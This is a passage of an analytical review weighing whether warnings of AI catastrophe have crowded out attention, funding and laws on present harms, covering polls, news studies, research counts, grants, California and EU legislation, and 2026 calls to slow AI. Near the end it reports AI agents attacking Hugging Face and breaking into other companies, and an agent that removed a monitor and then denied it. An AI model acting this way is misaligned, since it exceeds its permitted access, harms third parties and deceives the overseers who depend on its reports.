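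It is also unclear whether the public is becoming less worried about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues report steady concern at around 60 per cent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says concern fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. Both cite polling by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, so the two figures may come from differently worded questions.

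The Seismic paper treats the risk of extinction as real and aims to build public demand for rules that would reduce it, but it recommends talking about jobs and children instead. Critics of extinction talk might resent this use of present harms as a means to another end. Still, people who fear extinction would be giving present harms more publicity, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

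This research gives little reason to think that warnings of catastrophe have made the public care less about present harms. The warnings affect so few people that they are unlikely to displace worries about work and family. But most of the evidence predates the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that September, and readers may respond more strongly now that some headlines describe real events.

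### What the numbers showed in 2023

For evidence about institutions, Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on observations that Grunewald (not the philosopher Armin Grunwald) collected in late 2023, about half a year after extinction became a major news story. Grunewald looked at five things:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.
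- **Searches.** Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the leading AI ethics researchers and organisations held steady or rose.
- **Followers.** AI ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five.
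- **Environmentalism.** In rich countries, exposure to dirty air fell during a decade when climate change got far more attention.

Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected other searches, controlling for interest in AI generally. Most effects were close to zero. Searches about copyright seemed to fall, but people look up copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI.

This was useful early evidence that extinction talk had not simply pushed present harms aside, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. Nearly everything connected with AI was growing in 2023, so a rising number doesn't show how much faster it would have risen without the warnings. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 awards may have been settled before the warnings began. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side, considered each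 kind of evidence weak by itself and thought people would do better to argue about how large the risks are.

### News coverage and policy agendas

*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish opinion articles, starts from the common impression that much media attention has gone to human extinction. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, found otherwise in English-language news from 27 countries. They used a language model to assign one or more categories to each of 16,312 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that described some negative effect of AI.

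| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs and political deception | 50.6 per cent |
| Legal and rights, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9 per cent |
| Cognitive, including overreliance and mental health | 14.2 per cent |
| Content safety, including abusive images | 8.3 per cent |
| Existential | 7.2 per cent |
| Environmental | 1.9 per cent |

These categories only roughly match the distinction between present and hypothetical harms. A forecast that AI will take half of all office jobs counts as societal, though nobody has observed such losses. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and the language model's classifications often differed from those of human coders.

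Even allowing for large errors, extinction did not dominate the news. But the averages cover almost three years, so it could have dominated for a few weeks in 2023. They also can't show which articles editors would have run instead. Environmental damage is the best candidate for a neglected harm, with about a quarter as much coverage as existential risk. That may have changed since 2024 as opposition to data centres has grown. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly finds that journalists put more emphasis on tangible social harms than researchers do.

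American state governments have shown even less interest in AI escaping human control. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares reports by state AI committees with research on human-computer interaction and related subjects. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 61 per cent of the committee reports, and misinformation in 44 per cent. None of the reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals, though 48 per cent of the research papers did. Mentioning a topic is only a rough sign of attention, but the absence of any mention is hard to reconcile with the claim that fear of superintelligence dominates the agenda.

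National legislators also spend time on AI's effects on work. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examines debates on that subject in 33 parliaments and finds that lost jobs and insecure incomes make up 53.1 per cent of what members say about threats. The study covers only debates about work, so it cannot show how much time the same parliaments spent discussing extinction.

The critics have a better case about international meetings and company policies. At the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, three of the four round tables on risk dealt with dangers related to catastrophe. The organisers said other bodies were already handling problems such as bias. Swoboda and colleagues compare the summit to a climate summit, where nobody expects delegates to discuss local air pollution.

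AI companies publish safety frameworks that specify which abilities in a new model would require extra safeguards. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro observe that nearly all of these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most contain nothing that would require action if a model treated Black users worse than others. The two exceptions Silva and Oduro name are Nvidia's framework, which sends cases of large-scale unlawful discrimination to an ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

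Leaving discrimination out of one document does not prove that a company neglects it, since the company may deal with it elsewhere and the law already forbids much of it. But the frameworks influence which tests a company builds and which results can delay a product, and in this respect concern about catastrophe has shaped an agenda that includes little about discrimination. No one has shown that companies would have written binding rules about discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

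The answer for policy agendas therefore depends on the institution. The available counts give no sign that catastrophe has displaced present harms in state committees. Catastrophe clearly gets more attention than present harms at summits and in company frameworks, but the evidence does not show that present harms would otherwise have received that attention.

### Research papers and their authors

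Silva and Oduro also measured what AI researchers work on. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5 per cent) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent), with the sharpest increase between 2023 and 2024. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 but stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total. In 2025 safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time. At the seven conferences on machine learning and language processing, where most AI researchers publish, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2 per cent.

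Silva and Oduro say that safety has overshadowed ethics. They are right if they mean that safety has grown much faster, but the totals do not support the claim that ethics has shrunk. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total number of papers roughly tripled. The lower share at mainstream conferences is more worrying, since people who build AI systems are more likely to read papers there.

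Most of the safety papers also don't focus on catastrophe. Almost three quarters are about how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, or how to train them to behave. Only 28 of the 2,182 deal mainly with controlling AI that might resist, deceptive scheming, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological weapons. Much of the growth may therefore have come from the arrival of powerful language models, which gave researchers something new to study, rather than from fear of extinction.

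Silva and Oduro make a stronger point when they show that safety papers rarely mention harm to people or social groups. Only 11 per cent do, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, which usually place studies of biased language models under ethics. But Silva and Oduro also checked the wording of the 254 papers focused on race, whatever their classification, and only three described racial harm as a safety problem. Some of the others found that filters meant to make AI safer had harmed people who speak African American English. Safety researchers who never read such papers could build filters that cause the same harm.

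AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller studied 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. The links between the fields also depend on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher.

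Some of their other figures make the gap look smaller. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. This is less than the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were random, but more than the 15.0 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are thus poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers. Among authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent have work that matches keywords from both fields, though a single keyword can be enough for a match.

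Co-authorship is little evidence of whether AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics. If mostly different people work in the two fields, safety may have grown by recruiting new researchers, without taking anyone from ethics. It may also have attracted students who would otherwise have studied discrimination, and readers cannot tell which happened from a map of finished papers.

### Research money

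The number of papers on a topic is a poor guide to how much was spent on it. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper based only on computation can cost less than $1,000, while a careful study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. Research on present harms needs such studies more often, so equal budgets would produce far fewer papers about affected people. Past grant programmes, including OpenAI's and the British government's, have mainly supported technical work on safety.

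Private funding for AI safety is growing quickly. *AI safety philanthropic capital*, which models future donations, implies that the field received about $220 million in 2025 on a strict definition. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34 million in grants that year (86 per cent) went to AI work. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that another funder, Longview, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that the running total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026.

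Work on present harms has gained new money too. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to give people a say in how AI develops, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The first $18 million, announced in May 2026, supports public education, journalism, policy research and community groups, according to the foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

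The foundations' programme averages $100 million a year, a little under half of the estimated spending on safety in 2025. The two sums are not directly comparable, because the programme also funds the arts, education and much else besides research. Neither figure includes all government and company spending. But the foundations formed their coalition more than two years after extinction became a public issue, which is hard to explain if the warnings had persuaded donors to stop funding work on present harms.

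Work on present harms and work on AI catastrophe also have largely different donors. Foundations interested in labour and democracy were never likely to fund research on superintelligence, and those worried about extinction might never have funded studies of welfare software.

The balance could change if safety funding grows as much as *AI safety philanthropic capital* predicts. In its model, donations from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation reach about $6.8 billion a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 total. That depends on share prices and the donors' decisions. If it happened, research on present harms could suffer even if it kept all its grants, because universities would hire in the better-funded field and graduate students would follow the jobs.

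Nobody has yet shown that money for work on AI catastrophe came out of budgets for work on present harms, though this may have happened at public funders that pay for both. Those funders' records of rejected applications would be better evidence than another total of spending. The records could show whether funders began rejecting good proposals on present harms as safety programmes grew, and what the applicants studied instead.

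## Whether fear of catastrophe has slowed AI or stalled rules on present harms

Legislatures leave better records than grant committees because they publish the bills they reject and governors usually explain their vetoes. Those records can show whether bills on present harms failed because lawmakers were worried about extinction. Release dates, test scores and postponed projects are better evidence of whether that worry has slowed AI.

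### What California signed and vetoed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, as Gluck (2024) explains in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. Developers would have had to give the state attorney general their safety plans and be able to shut down models they controlled. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz sums up most of these requirements as having, disclosing and following a safety policy.

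California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he noted that California has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Hill quotes his warning about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. He also objected that the bill considered only a model's size and cost, not whether it was used in high-risk settings, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes a statement that welcomed the veto and offered to work on deepfakes and child safety instead. In this case, people used present harms as a reason to reject a rule about catastrophe, the reverse of what the distraction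 argument predicts.

That same month Newsom signed three laws against election deepfakes, which are among the toughest in the country according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. A federal judge struck down two of them in 2025, one because it violated free speech and the other because it conflicted with a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post.

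The table compares these measures with others from the same two years. They are well-known cases, not a random sample.

| Measure | Kind of harm | Outcome | A main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic | Vetoed | It would discourage innovation |
| California election deepfake laws (2024) | Present | Signed, but two of three struck down | Free speech and federal internet law |
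| Colorado law on discrimination by AI (2024) | Present | Signed, then postponed | Cost to businesses |
| Federal Take It Down Act, on sexual images shared without consent (2025) | Present | Signed | Websites might remove lawful material |
| California SB 53, on the most advanced models (2025) | Catastrophic | Signed | States would create a patchwork of rules |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots (2025) | Present | Signed | It covered too many products |
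| California SB 7, on software that disciplines or fires workers (2025) | Present | Vetoed | Burden on employers |

None of the objections was that lawmakers should deal with extinction first. People who wanted fewer rules made similar arguments about cost and innovation against both kinds of bill.

In autumn 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, vetoed SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated decisions and have a person review dismissals. These decisions are the most useful example for critics of catastrophe talk, who could argue that Newsom protected Californians from hypothetical harms but not from present ones. But the bills would have imposed costs on very different numbers of businesses, which explains the decisions well enough without assuming that fear of catastrophe influenced the veto. SB 53's main duties apply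 only to AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had endorsed it. SB 7 would have applied to employers throughout the state, and their lobbyists fought it. Newsom said it would burden businesses that used even the most innocuous tools.

Legislators' stated reasons may not be their real ones, and the legislative record leaves out bills that nobody had time to draft. The record can still rule out the simplest version of the complaint, that concern about catastrophe makes a legislature neglect everything else.

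### Two timetables in Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement on extinction. The draft banned a few practices, such as some social scoring by governments, and set strict duties for "high-risk" software, including programs that sort job applicants or judge who gets credit. After ChatGPT appeared, negotiators added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include loss of human control.

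Joanna Bryson suspected that the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI was meant to disrupt the EU's AI Act. The act still came into force in August 2024. Legislators had added rules about catastrophe but left the rules on present harms in hiring and credit intact.

But the two sets of rules have different timetables. The bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The duties for high-risk software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for hiring software. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that it wanted to make compliance cheaper. European leaders were also worried about falling behind the United States and China.

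Europe has been quicker to apply its rules on runaway AI than its rules on biased hiring, and a job applicant could reasonably complain about that. But fear of runaway AI is a poor explanation for the difference, because the Commission gave other reasons and industry had been pressing it to delay the hiring rules.

### Attempts to block state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. The ban would have covered laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as catastrophic risk. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, partly because senators wanted to protect children and musicians. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and singled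 out Colorado's law on discrimination.

The 2025 attempt to block American rules on present harms was the broadest yet, and its backers cited growth and national competition. Some people who warned of catastrophe opposed it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that he publicly opposed the attempt and that any federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas.

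Mowshowitz, who also fears catastrophe, is more willing to bargain. He agrees that states must stay free to regulate the most advanced models, but sees room for federal law to override them on "mundane" matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. If Congress makes that trade, people will have lost some protection against present harms because of concern about catastrophe. So far the trade is only one writer's suggestion, but it is a more plausible way for rules on catastrophe to displace rules on present harms than a general shortage of attention.

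### The calls to slow down in 2026

The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company four months later.

The 2026 calls for action on slowing AI came from inside the companies. In June, Anthropic proposed a coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but did not ask for one to start (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatures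 a few days later.

In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and asked for a slowdown. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what misaligned models could do.

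In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the speed of development. Under one of these limits, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. He rejects a general pause.

### How fast AI moved in the same months

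In September, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported slower development. Between 9 and 18 November, their three companies released new flagship models. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, titled its November report on Google's model *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks.

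Test scores rose too. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. Bogaart and colleagues also found that the computing capacity companies add each quarter was doubling every nine months.

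The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR, whose evaluators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the result.

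These figures show that the warnings have not stopped AI or made its progress slow by past standards, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Suppose AI assistance doubles a company's speed and extra caution then cuts that speed by a tenth. The company would still move 1.8 times as fast as before, and an observer would see only acceleration. Measuring the loss would require a comparison group, like the foreign scientists in the study of stem cell funding, but no leading laboratory has ignored both the warnings and its competitors' reactions to them.

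The November releases also came too early to test the effect of the 2026 calls. Companies probably planned and trained much of what they released that month before Amodei's first essay, so any slowdown would appear mainly in 2027. Even then, measurement error could easily hide a delay of a few weeks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

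In the long run, fear of catastrophe may have made AI arrive sooner. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might do with advanced AI, and some of its staff left to found Anthropic for similar reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. In 2023 Altman said Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate human-level AI, because he got so many people interested in it. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but the history of both companies gives his remark some support.

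### What companies have held back

Several companies have delayed particular models, and the dates give a better idea of the effect of worry than the overall pace does.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, but withheld the full version in case people used it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had already published a copy of their own. Concern about a hypothetical harm had delayed public use of the program by at most nine months, and the program had few practical applications.

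Anthropic says it had a version of its chatbot Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. The delay probably lost Anthropic a great deal of business, but it harmed the public much less, because people who wanted a chatbot could use a competitor's.

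OpenAI paused its training in July 2026 after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The pause followed a documented event, so it is weak evidence about whether forecasts cause delay.

Anthropic's latest delay is a clearer example. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision. He considered six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

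This case passes the first two of the four tests of delay, since the company was otherwise going to start training and says it waited for safety reasons. Whether people will lose anything depends on what the model would have done for them, which no one has measured. A rough calculation on optimistic assumptions shows how large the loss could be. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If those cures eventually prevent 30 million deaths a year and arrive six weeks late, about 3.5 million people will die who could have lived.

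By the expected-loss rule, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 2,300. But the figure of 3.5 million holds only if the cures come, a six-week wait at one company delays them by six weeks, and laboratory work and clinical trials would not have held them up anyway. The model's immediate usefulness is also easy to overstate. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six current models on tasks from Epoch's own office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

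In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated how the proposed waiting periods would affect progress if AI were to automate its own development. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted as an experiment delayed it by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model, but it is still small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend entirely on the simulation, since nobody has observed AI automating its own development.

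The people most afraid of catastrophe think these delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. If governments did what Lifland asks, the delay argument would matter far more than it does for a six-week wait.

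### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but that such checks would be unworkable for the many small, customised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks had been making similar charges since September. He suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*), and he told CBS News that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

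The point about fixed costs is economically sound. A $5 million assessment adds 0.01 per cent to the expenses of a company that spends $50 billion a year and doubles those of one that spends $5 million. Whether this matters depends on which companies a law covers, and SB 53 largely avoids the problem with its $500 million threshold. The drawback is that a threshold exempts small companies, whose models can also be dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that anyone can download and alter.

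The history of SB 1047 does not fit well with the charge that rules about catastrophe mainly protect the largest developers, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all criticised the bill. Companies might still welcome a federal law that they had helped to write. Investors did not seem alarmed by Amodei's proposals. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day he published them and announced the training delay, though one day's trading cannot show why they rose.

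Sacks would instead let people sue for damage. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, contrasts this with a system in which the government approves models, and notes that strict European liability rules begin on 9 December 2026. Amodei also wants to keep liability, but says it cannot ensure safety without regulation. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes the danger of capture seriously but concludes that the government should regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

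Events so far are closer to what Timnit Gebru means by regulatory capture, in which companies police themselves. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's warnings met resistance in Washington in September. Two weeks later, the companies signed voluntary standards at the White House. There were still no new laws by early December, according to VandeHei and Allen. That does not prove the executives wanted this result, since Trump and Congress had their own reasons for not acting.

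### A lawsuit over slowing down

Existing law can also discourage AI companies from slowing development. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slower development amounted to an unlawful agreement between competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

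Subscribers who want damages have to show that the agreement injured them, for instance by leaving them with a worse or more expensive chatbot. The releases that autumn will make this difficult to prove. But good intentions may not protect the companies if they did agree. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

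Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Without an exemption or guidance, a cautious company may slow down alone, as Anthropic is doing, or may not slow down at all.

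### Investigations after the agent incidents

Regulators have begun to investigate what AI agents did in 2026. In October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It is relying on its long-standing power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it did not need a law about rogue AI.

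Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of the same two companies, perhaps that month. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, although the break-ins harmed companies not involved in the research.

Both inquiries respond to documented events, but the European one depends on powers that legislators created before those events. They agreed the rules on systemic risk in 2023, when loss of control over AI agents was still hypothetical. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If Europe had waited for an incident before legislating, its officials would probably have been drafting a law that autumn.

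Forecasts were a less exact guide in California. SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July attack injured nobody, so it may not have qualified. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that removed a monitor in October and then denied it comes closer to that description.

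Lawmakers are now using both kinds of evidence. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws on advanced AI urged companies to agree on a common pace until safety research catches up. They wanted protection against a catastrophe that has not happened. Amodei similarly starts from the July attack, but his argument for speed limits depends on a prediction that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet.
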